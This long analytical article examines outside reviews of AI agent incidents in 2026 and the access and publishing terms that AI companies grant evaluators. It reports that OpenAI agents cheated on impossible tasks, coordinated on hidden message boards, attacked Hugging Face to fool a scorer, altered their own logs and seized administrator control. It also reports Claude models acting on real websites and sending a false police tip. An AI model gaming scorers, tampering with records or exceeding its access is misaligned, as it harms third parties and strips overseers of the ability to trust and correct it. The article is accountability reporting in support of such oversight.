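The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was reasonable, and the answer was largely yes, because the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. But the terms excluded the question of how training had produced agents that would respond to an impossible task by attacking another company. Someone who read only the outside report could therefore blame the benchmark too much.

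OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, which Wijk and colleagues give at the top of the web version of their report. Virtually all the transcripts the researchers read dated from July 7 or later, which is why some accounts give a shorter period. The researchers saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the system that had hosted the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to that system then, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. The researchers' evidence supported the end date, but they had no mandate to check the start date.

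The choice of questions excluded more than the date limits did. OpenAI discloses in its own report that a security alert on June 27 led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, a day before the agents set up a new message board. Both warnings fall within the permitted dates, but none of the seven questions covered whether OpenAI had responded to them properly.

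The outside researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a model that has just hacked another company is sensible, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

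### Redaction

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, which covered most of what the researchers had to say because they had learned almost everything from its private records. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 quotations in their private version. They paraphrased other passages. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

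To guard against unmarked redactions, the report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The researchers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each important redaction, and the statement was meant to warn readers if they failed. Other reviewers could usefully copy this safeguard, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of what was important and can't cover evidence that OpenAI never showed them.

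### How more transcripts changed the findings

The findings changed a great deal between the first visit and the last, mainly because OpenAI supplied more records.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could establish |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 200 more, all of OpenAI's choosing | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same set of about 285 | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
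| August 15–16 | 1,196 from a broader search, or about 1,300 in total after overlaps | The history of the agents' large joint projects, and proof that some had altered their own records |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". Such a search would tend to find the agents that broke into systems and miss many of those that organised the others. On the second visit, the researchers tested the set by looking for the agents that had written a random sample of messages from the board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could trace only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. That sample was tiny, but OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter of them.

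For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the main test period that a simple search linked to the message board. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set. Because many transcripts were missing short stretches, they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

A misunderstanding about one name shows how much the missing records mattered. The researchers had taken PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had directed hundreds of others. If they had published after the two days originally planned, they would have missed the most important organiser of the cheating.

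OpenAI deserves some credit for repeating a test that made its own selection look inadequate, confirming the result and supplying the missing records. But the researchers had asked for broader data on August 3, and OpenAI had at first preferred to continue with the smaller set because collecting more would take time. The researchers had no right to a third visit, and the report would have been much weaker without it.

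### Analysis by a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process, so three people could have read only a small fraction of them. The three had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That OpenAI model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Sol's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the researchers had review the case,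 suggested that the first had been too harsh.

Wijk and colleagues disclose all of this and add that they could not rule out deliberate deception by Sol. They found no specific case, but doubt they would have noticed one.

The problem affects some findings much more than others. The researchers could check whether a message came from a particular transcript, and OpenAI confirmed the exact times of 20 actions for them. They were much less able to catch errors when Sol reported finding little or nothing. For example, they concluded from Sol's searches that agents often tried to get past automated checks but very rarely tried to deceive people. However, an earlier search for deception had completely missed the agents' altered records. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, but this is only modest support because it was studying its own models' records too.

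A model from another company would have been better for at least part of the work. The researchers do not explain why they did not use one. OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its confidential transcripts to a competitor, but an openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided that problem.

### What each report added

The outside report gives a much better account of what the agents wrote and did together. Agents took on roles, assigned one another work and sometimes ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to join the attack. Sol's search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

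OpenAI's report covers most of what the outsiders' terms left out. It says that agents began using the improvised message boards during training in May. It also describes how agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on July 19. Some of those agents ran on a different research model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra, so the problem extended beyond the two models in the Hugging Face attack.

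To explain the incident, OpenAI reports that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one example, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had increased during one run that helped to produce the main model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same throughout that run, but serious cases rose sharply.

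These are significant admissions that a company hoping only to protect itself could have left out. But a rise during training does not show which part of the training caused it. METR had proposed a stronger test, which was to remove parts of the training data and see what changed, but OpenAI does not report doing this. The outside researchers could not check OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description is hard to accept because the behavior behind the incident was not rare, though the particular chain of events may well have been. OpenAI's own evidence about training supports this, as does the outside report, in which several OpenAI researchers say that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

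The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since in an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The researchers had no time to check those labels carefully. Still, their version is more worrying, because an agent that learns to fool a scorer can make its failures look like successes.

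The two reports disagree more directly about altered records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The outside researchers found altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's plan for catching future misbehaviour relies heavily on monitoring agents' reasoning and actions.

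OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight from this incident, and a familiar problem is easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Neither claim was within the outside researchers' scope.

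CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI by assisting its lawyers. Companies use the same arrangement to claim legal privilege after data breaches. OpenAI does not specify which findings CrowdStrike validated.

Neither report explains why OpenAI's staff let the June test continue or who approved the restart in July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it was still reviewing that response when it published. The reports also don't establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The outside researchers could not find out why many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspected that some outside process had ended the runs. If so, that process may have stopped the coordinators by accident, more than a week before OpenAI realised what was happening.

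### A precedent, but for what?

In a footnote to METR's report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this concern influenced "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. OpenAI commented on successive drafts four times between August 2 and August 24.

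Few reviewers admit to this kind of pressure, and the researchers deserve credit for doing so. But readers still cannot correct for it, because they cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without it. Publishing the drafts once the confidential details no longer mattered would help, if OpenAI allowed it.

Some critics concluded that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the questions and dates, and could cut non-public facts or decline to invite the researchers again, yet could still tell the public that outsiders had investigated. Critics also thought three people were far too few, and asked why the review had left out the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Some thought the researchers should have withdrawn when they could not get the earlier records. Others wanted compulsory investigations of serious incidents. Members of Congress have since proposed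 giving a federal regulator the power to evaluate advanced models.

The complaints about scope are right. The case that the researchers should have withdrawn is weaker, because the public would then have had only OpenAI's account and would not have known about the altered transcripts. Threatening to withdraw might have won better terms, but the researchers would have had to be willing to do it. They published the terms and listed what they had not examined, which is more than the law firms hired by Microsoft and OpenAI have done in public.

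Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigation. That is fair for how early OpenAI let them in and how many records it eventually shared. But the terms are a poor precedent compared with METR's own proposal, which The Decoder summarised in July.

| What METR proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Identify the models and the conditions of the incident | Done, with some details of the main model redacted |
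| Establish which safeguards were active | Partly done, but how well they worked was out of scope |
| Study the agents' reasoning, deception and collusion | Done, mostly through AI analysis |
| Find out whether agents would do worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
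| Run all the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol was available |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing small parts |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Not part of the work |

The work succeeded as the kind of quick first inquiry that METR's proposal allowed for, since the report came out four weeks after the agreement. But a first inquiry should lead to a second, and the terms did not provide for one. METR had good reason to want the wider questions answered. In May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents at four leading AI companies knowingly acted against their users' intentions. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

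### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all work with the main model on July 25. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, was keeping its largest planned training run on hold and would rewrite its safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety.

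The outside review probably had little to do with these decisions. OpenAI had seen drafts of the review by then, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own rules required it to pause development at that level.

The plan in OpenAI's August report has four parts:

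- **Containment.** High-risk agents should run behind several independent barriers, with no direct route to the internet.
- **Monitoring.** AI monitors should read agents' reasoning during training and testing. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the work.
- **Training.** OpenAI should discourage cheating more consistently and set thresholds for stepping in when misbehaviour appears during training.
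- **Incident response.** A new procedure should settle who has to hear about misbehaving agents and who can stop them.

The fourth part addresses the failure in June most directly, when staff had noticed the message board but let the test go on.

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published this plan, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Staff had let the test continue in June, so the pause suggests the company had become more cautious. But the new incident means the August changes had either failed or not yet taken full effect. METR and Redwood had been unable to assess those changes.

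OpenAI has since removed all live internet access from frontier training. Its strongest models now continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These details come from OpenAI, which agreed the same month to let four outside groups work inside the company.

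## What access and publishing rights do AI companies grant reviewers?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had incidents with its AI agents in the summer of 2026 and promised an outside review. It has since given METR much deeper access than OpenAI gave its three reviewers in August, but that access has not always let the public see more of the evidence.

### Anthropic's incidents and the promised review

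After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour and reported on July 30 that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

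On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* followed with a disclosure covering more of the company's work. Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, it had worked around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

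In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A reviewer who could read internal messages could establish how long it took for anyone at Anthropic to notice the tip, and how much longer it took for someone to tell the police.

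On September 9 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its agent incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an independent review of the July and August incidents and promises more information within weeks. METR does not appear to have published that review by early December. Its November 23 list of updates did not include the review, but that list also omits the OpenAI report, so it is incomplete. METR's home page on December 5 featured the OpenAI report and other work at Anthropic, so a finished review would probably have been there too. The terms METR is working under are also unclear, as is whether the review covers the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October.

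### The promise of editorial independence

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access close to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this immediately. He also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Within days OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

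The evaluators had conditions of their own. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter signed by dozens of people, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) summarises its demands:

- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
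- They should be able to reach the board and other governing bodies.
- They should be free to publish their results, without retaliation.
- Each company should admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities.

The forum's members stood to benefit from these terms, but the terms also address weaknesses in the OpenAI review. The researchers could not search the company's systems themselves and had no right to the third visit that changed their findings. Access to the board would let evaluators bypass the executives whose decisions they were criticising.

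On October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, a less generous position than their public one. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies still wanted strict control on October 5, though one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts.

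Anthropic confirmed part of the story. A company's right to comment on new evaluators' drafts is reasonable, but a right to approve the final report goes much further. Requiring approval gives the least freedom to the reviewers with the fewest ties to the company.

Anthropic also described its arrangements with established evaluators more favorably than at least one of its agreements justified. Although METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review that came out on October 20, but did not.

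Second-hand accounts disagree about a contract that Reuters saw. Stan writes that the contract lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that some contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's account fits better with the redaction rights both companies have described.

### The agreements of October and November

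Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), Transluce (which builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings).

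| | Anthropic with METR, October | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with company equipment, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Work inside the company, with the level of access unclear |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Agreed with each organisation |
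| Who may redact | Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Power to delay | Unclear | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Payment | METR took none for its August to October assessment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models | Unclear |
| Right to disclose the terms | METR may disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it | Reviewers may disclose large cuts, according to OpenAI |
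| Incidents included | Part of Amodei's September proposal, but it is unclear whether METR can open an inquiry itself | Unclear |

The last row matters most for the next incident. OpenAI and its outside reviewers did not agree on terms until eight days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator would already have a desk, a login and some knowledge of the systems, and could start the same day. But that advantage disappears if the evaluator's standing agreement excludes incidents, because the company would then choose the questions and dates again.

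The power to delay publication also matters more after an incident than in a routine assessment, because a company facing lawsuits or a congressional hearing has a reason to ask for more time. OpenAI's term is weaker than a veto, but its effect depends on whether a reviewer can refuse a delay and how long a delay can last.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Faculty, and The Next Web reported in September that Anthropic acknowledged the arrangement should not work this way.

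### What a reviewer can say about evidence it may not publish

METR's review of October 20 concerned Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

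The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reviewers could not publish the withheld examples, but they could report that the examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This tells readers which way to adjust their opinion, but not by how much. The reviewers could have said the same thing if monitors had missed one minor action, which would justify a small adjustment, or a long series of serious ones, which would justify a large one.

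Anthropic made no redactions. After the company's feedback, METR made only minor wording changes and clarifications and improved some of its methodology. The reviewers had weak formal rights but still published an unwelcome judgement. This is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved on this occasion, but a weaker guide to how it would use a veto after a serious incident, when a harsh report could do it far more harm.

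METR later had much deeper access at Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff worked on an assessment inside the company and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face review. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

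METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

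Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment. That right is broader than the "narrow" redactions described in the October announcement, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The work began in August, so older terms may explain the difference. Still, a promise not to veto a report is worth much less if the company can remove most of the reasoning behind it.

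The public part still included findings that readers could dispute. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, as possible reasons for the gap.

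Reading the private risk report also let METR check the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had, which readers could not have discovered from the public report alone.

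METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has used two other techniques that reviewers of incidents could copy. In March 2026, it read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). This let readers learn whether an outsider thought Anthropic had a good reason to hide the redacted passages.

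In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Reuters reported that the companies also fear embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They have discussed having staff observe evaluators at work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

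The concern about trade secrets is strongest for an assessment like METR's in November, because competitors would especially like to know how quickly a company's research is improving and why. Much of what reviewers need to investigate an incident is less valuable to competitors, such as who saw the first alert, how long that person took to report it and who decided to continue the test. Both companies were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations, as Reuters pointed out, so they had reasons unrelated to competition to dislike embarrassing findings.

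A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For example, if a change in training caused an incident, the explanation may be the review's most important finding but also reveal the company's most valuable secret.

Cotra gives a reason to publish more of this evidence than the companies would like. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider can confirm or reject. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on it. If evaluators have to rely on judgement, other researchers need to see the evidence to assess that judgement.

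Leaks are a separate and real problem. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security incidents from earlier that year. In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits for publicly available models. METR was accustomed to heavy use and had no spending limit on the key, partly because the developer had given it the credits for free.

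In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. Before that report, METR had taken the vulnerable service down and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

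METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. The exposed data was not in METR's most sensitive category, which includes training methods and companies' internal incidents. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and expanded its monitoring. This account is METR's own, although an outside security consultant validated its findings on the March incident.

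These were serious mistakes for an organisation that asks companies to trust it with their secrets. They justify strict security but not control over publication, because reading METR's reports before release would have prevented neither mistake. Anthropic's requirement that evaluators use company equipment in company offices addresses the problem more directly. Company observers are harder to justify because, although they might catch someone copying files, employees would probably say less about a manager's mistake with a colleague listening.

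### When the evaluator's test caused the incident

Evaluators also run dangerous tests themselves, and some went wrong in July 2026. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, gave agents hacking exercises in an environment it thought was isolated. It told the agents they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected.

One exercise had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, then found and used login credentials there. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on August 4, relying on Irregular's own investigation for some details. Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data and was still auditing the incident. It had also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other companies' models. Anthropic likewise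 attributed the three break-ins it disclosed on July 30 to a mistake in an outside evaluator's environment, though it is unclear whether that evaluator was Irregular.

Irregular was right to begin the investigation, since it knew its own systems best and had to stop the tests. But it was also examining its own mistake. An evaluator in that position has an interest in emphasising the model's behaviour over the faulty test setup. The AI company has the opposite interest, since a misconfigured test is less alarming than a model that attacks strangers. If the two want to keep working together, they may also settle on an account that embarrasses neither.

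Public bodies can have the same conflict. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access for its test but did not explicitly tell them how they could use it, which it later identified as a possible contributing cause of the 19 unsanctioned events it found. Two of the events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. AISI detected the activity on July 28, three days after the test began, and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3.

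In both cases, a third organisation should have checked the account given by the organisation that ran the test. METR was a candidate because an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, although METR had also run that scan itself.

### A small pool of reviewers

Nobody has published a count of the people who can investigate a frontier model's behaviour, but the agreements give some idea. Anthropic and OpenAI together named only six organisations as evaluators in October and November, and both named METR. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. Not all of the six named organisations could do the same job, since an expert in biological weapons cannot necessarily reconstruct what a thousand software agents did.

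METR's roles therefore overlap in ways that stricter professions would try to avoid. On June 26 it published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than three weeks later, that model took part in the Hugging Face attack, which METR then helped investigate. An investigator who had recently evaluated a model might be reluctant to conclude that they had missed a warning sign, although there is no evidence that such reluctance affected METR's report.

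Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can remove it at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

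The argument about removal is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner, so the comparison between the two fails on this point. The argument about closeness is less conclusive, because METR has repeatedly published judgements that Anthropic would not have welcomed. METR also does not need fees from the companies it reviews, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from them, which is in tension with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company.

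Reviewers can also gain bargaining power from being scarce. After the next incident, an AI company that wants the public to believe its account will have few credible organisations to call, so METR could refuse to take part without better terms. The forum's open letter was an attempt to set such terms collectively. It will work only if the other evaluators also refuse to take part without them, because a company that dislikes METR's conditions can still hire a firm that lets it approve the report.

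## Who could investigate if the company did not choose?

An AI company that dislikes METR's terms can hire someone else, but after a crash, an American airline cannot choose its investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, runs the investigation and decides which companies may help.

### How a safety board works

The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident and many serious rail, pipeline and shipping accidents, and it can choose to investigate road crashes. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, generally gives its work priority over other federal investigations, although the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general decides that a crime may have caused the accident. A major investigation has five main steps:

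1. Investigators collect evidence. They can inspect the site and the company's records, and the Board can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.
2. The Board names "parties", organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the aircraft's manufacturer. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties' staff report to the NTSB, and nobody in a legal or litigation role may join them.
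3. Investigators write factual reports. The parties check these for accuracy, and the NTSB puts them in a public file.
4. The NTSB analyses the facts without the parties. They may propose a cause and recommendations, but those proposals also go into the public file.
5. The Board's members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, debate the final report at a public meeting.

The company therefore contributes its engineers' knowledge without setting the questions, editing the analysis or deciding what to publish. The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and said it would subpoena any further records it needed.

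The NTSB does not decide who should pay. Federal law bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the investigators' factual findings can still be used in court. This rule eases the fear of lawsuits that leads companies' lawyers to discourage written reports, and the public still gets a written explanation.

The Board also tracks its recommendations and judges the responses itself, whereas Meta assessed its own progress on BSR's recommendations. By the NTSB's count, recipients have responded acceptably to roughly four in five of its recommendations since 1967. But it cannot make anyone comply. Around 1970 it began urging railways to install systems that automatically stop trains before a collision. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

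The NTSB has already investigated a death involving a technology company's software. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Board published preliminary facts after about two months and its conclusions after 20. It mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight of the tests. A reviewer hired by Uber would have had little access to the state's account. The NTSB also criticises federal regulators. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, the Board cited weak enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration as a contributing factor in the Boeing case.

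The party system is the NTSB's most disputed feature. Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* argues that it creates a conflict of interest, because the companies helping the investigators are often the ones that victims will sue. Kreindler, a law firm that represents such victims, has its own interest, but the objection is sound. The NTSB relies on the parties because it has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. People who dispute its conclusions can ask it to reconsider, but the ruling Kreindler describes prevents them from appealing to a court.

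### The board that a memo could end

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which disproved Microsoft's explanation of the Exchange Online break-in, was the nearest American equivalent for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under a presidential order. It had up to 20 part-time members from federal agencies and private companies, including security firms. Members with a conflict of interest had to step aside.

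The Board had no power to compel evidence. The Biden administration asked Congress for a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not grant it. Microsoft cooperated anyway, perhaps because the government was one of its largest customers and one of the hackers' victims, but a company with less to lose could have refused.

The Board published three reviews. It was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Board's. The Board never published that review. Congress created the NTSB by statute, so ending it would take another statute.

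### What the law requires after an AI incident

As of early December 2026, AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require, or will soon require, companies to report some incidents, but none requires an independent investigation.

| Rule and status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Not required |
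| New York's RAISE Act, signed but not in force until January 1, 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office | Not required |
| EU AI Act, binding | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish the report | Not required, though officials may evaluate a model |
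| EU code of practice, voluntary | Similar to the Act, with explicit mention of serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | As under the Act | No duty to publish the report | Not required; the company analyses the root cause |

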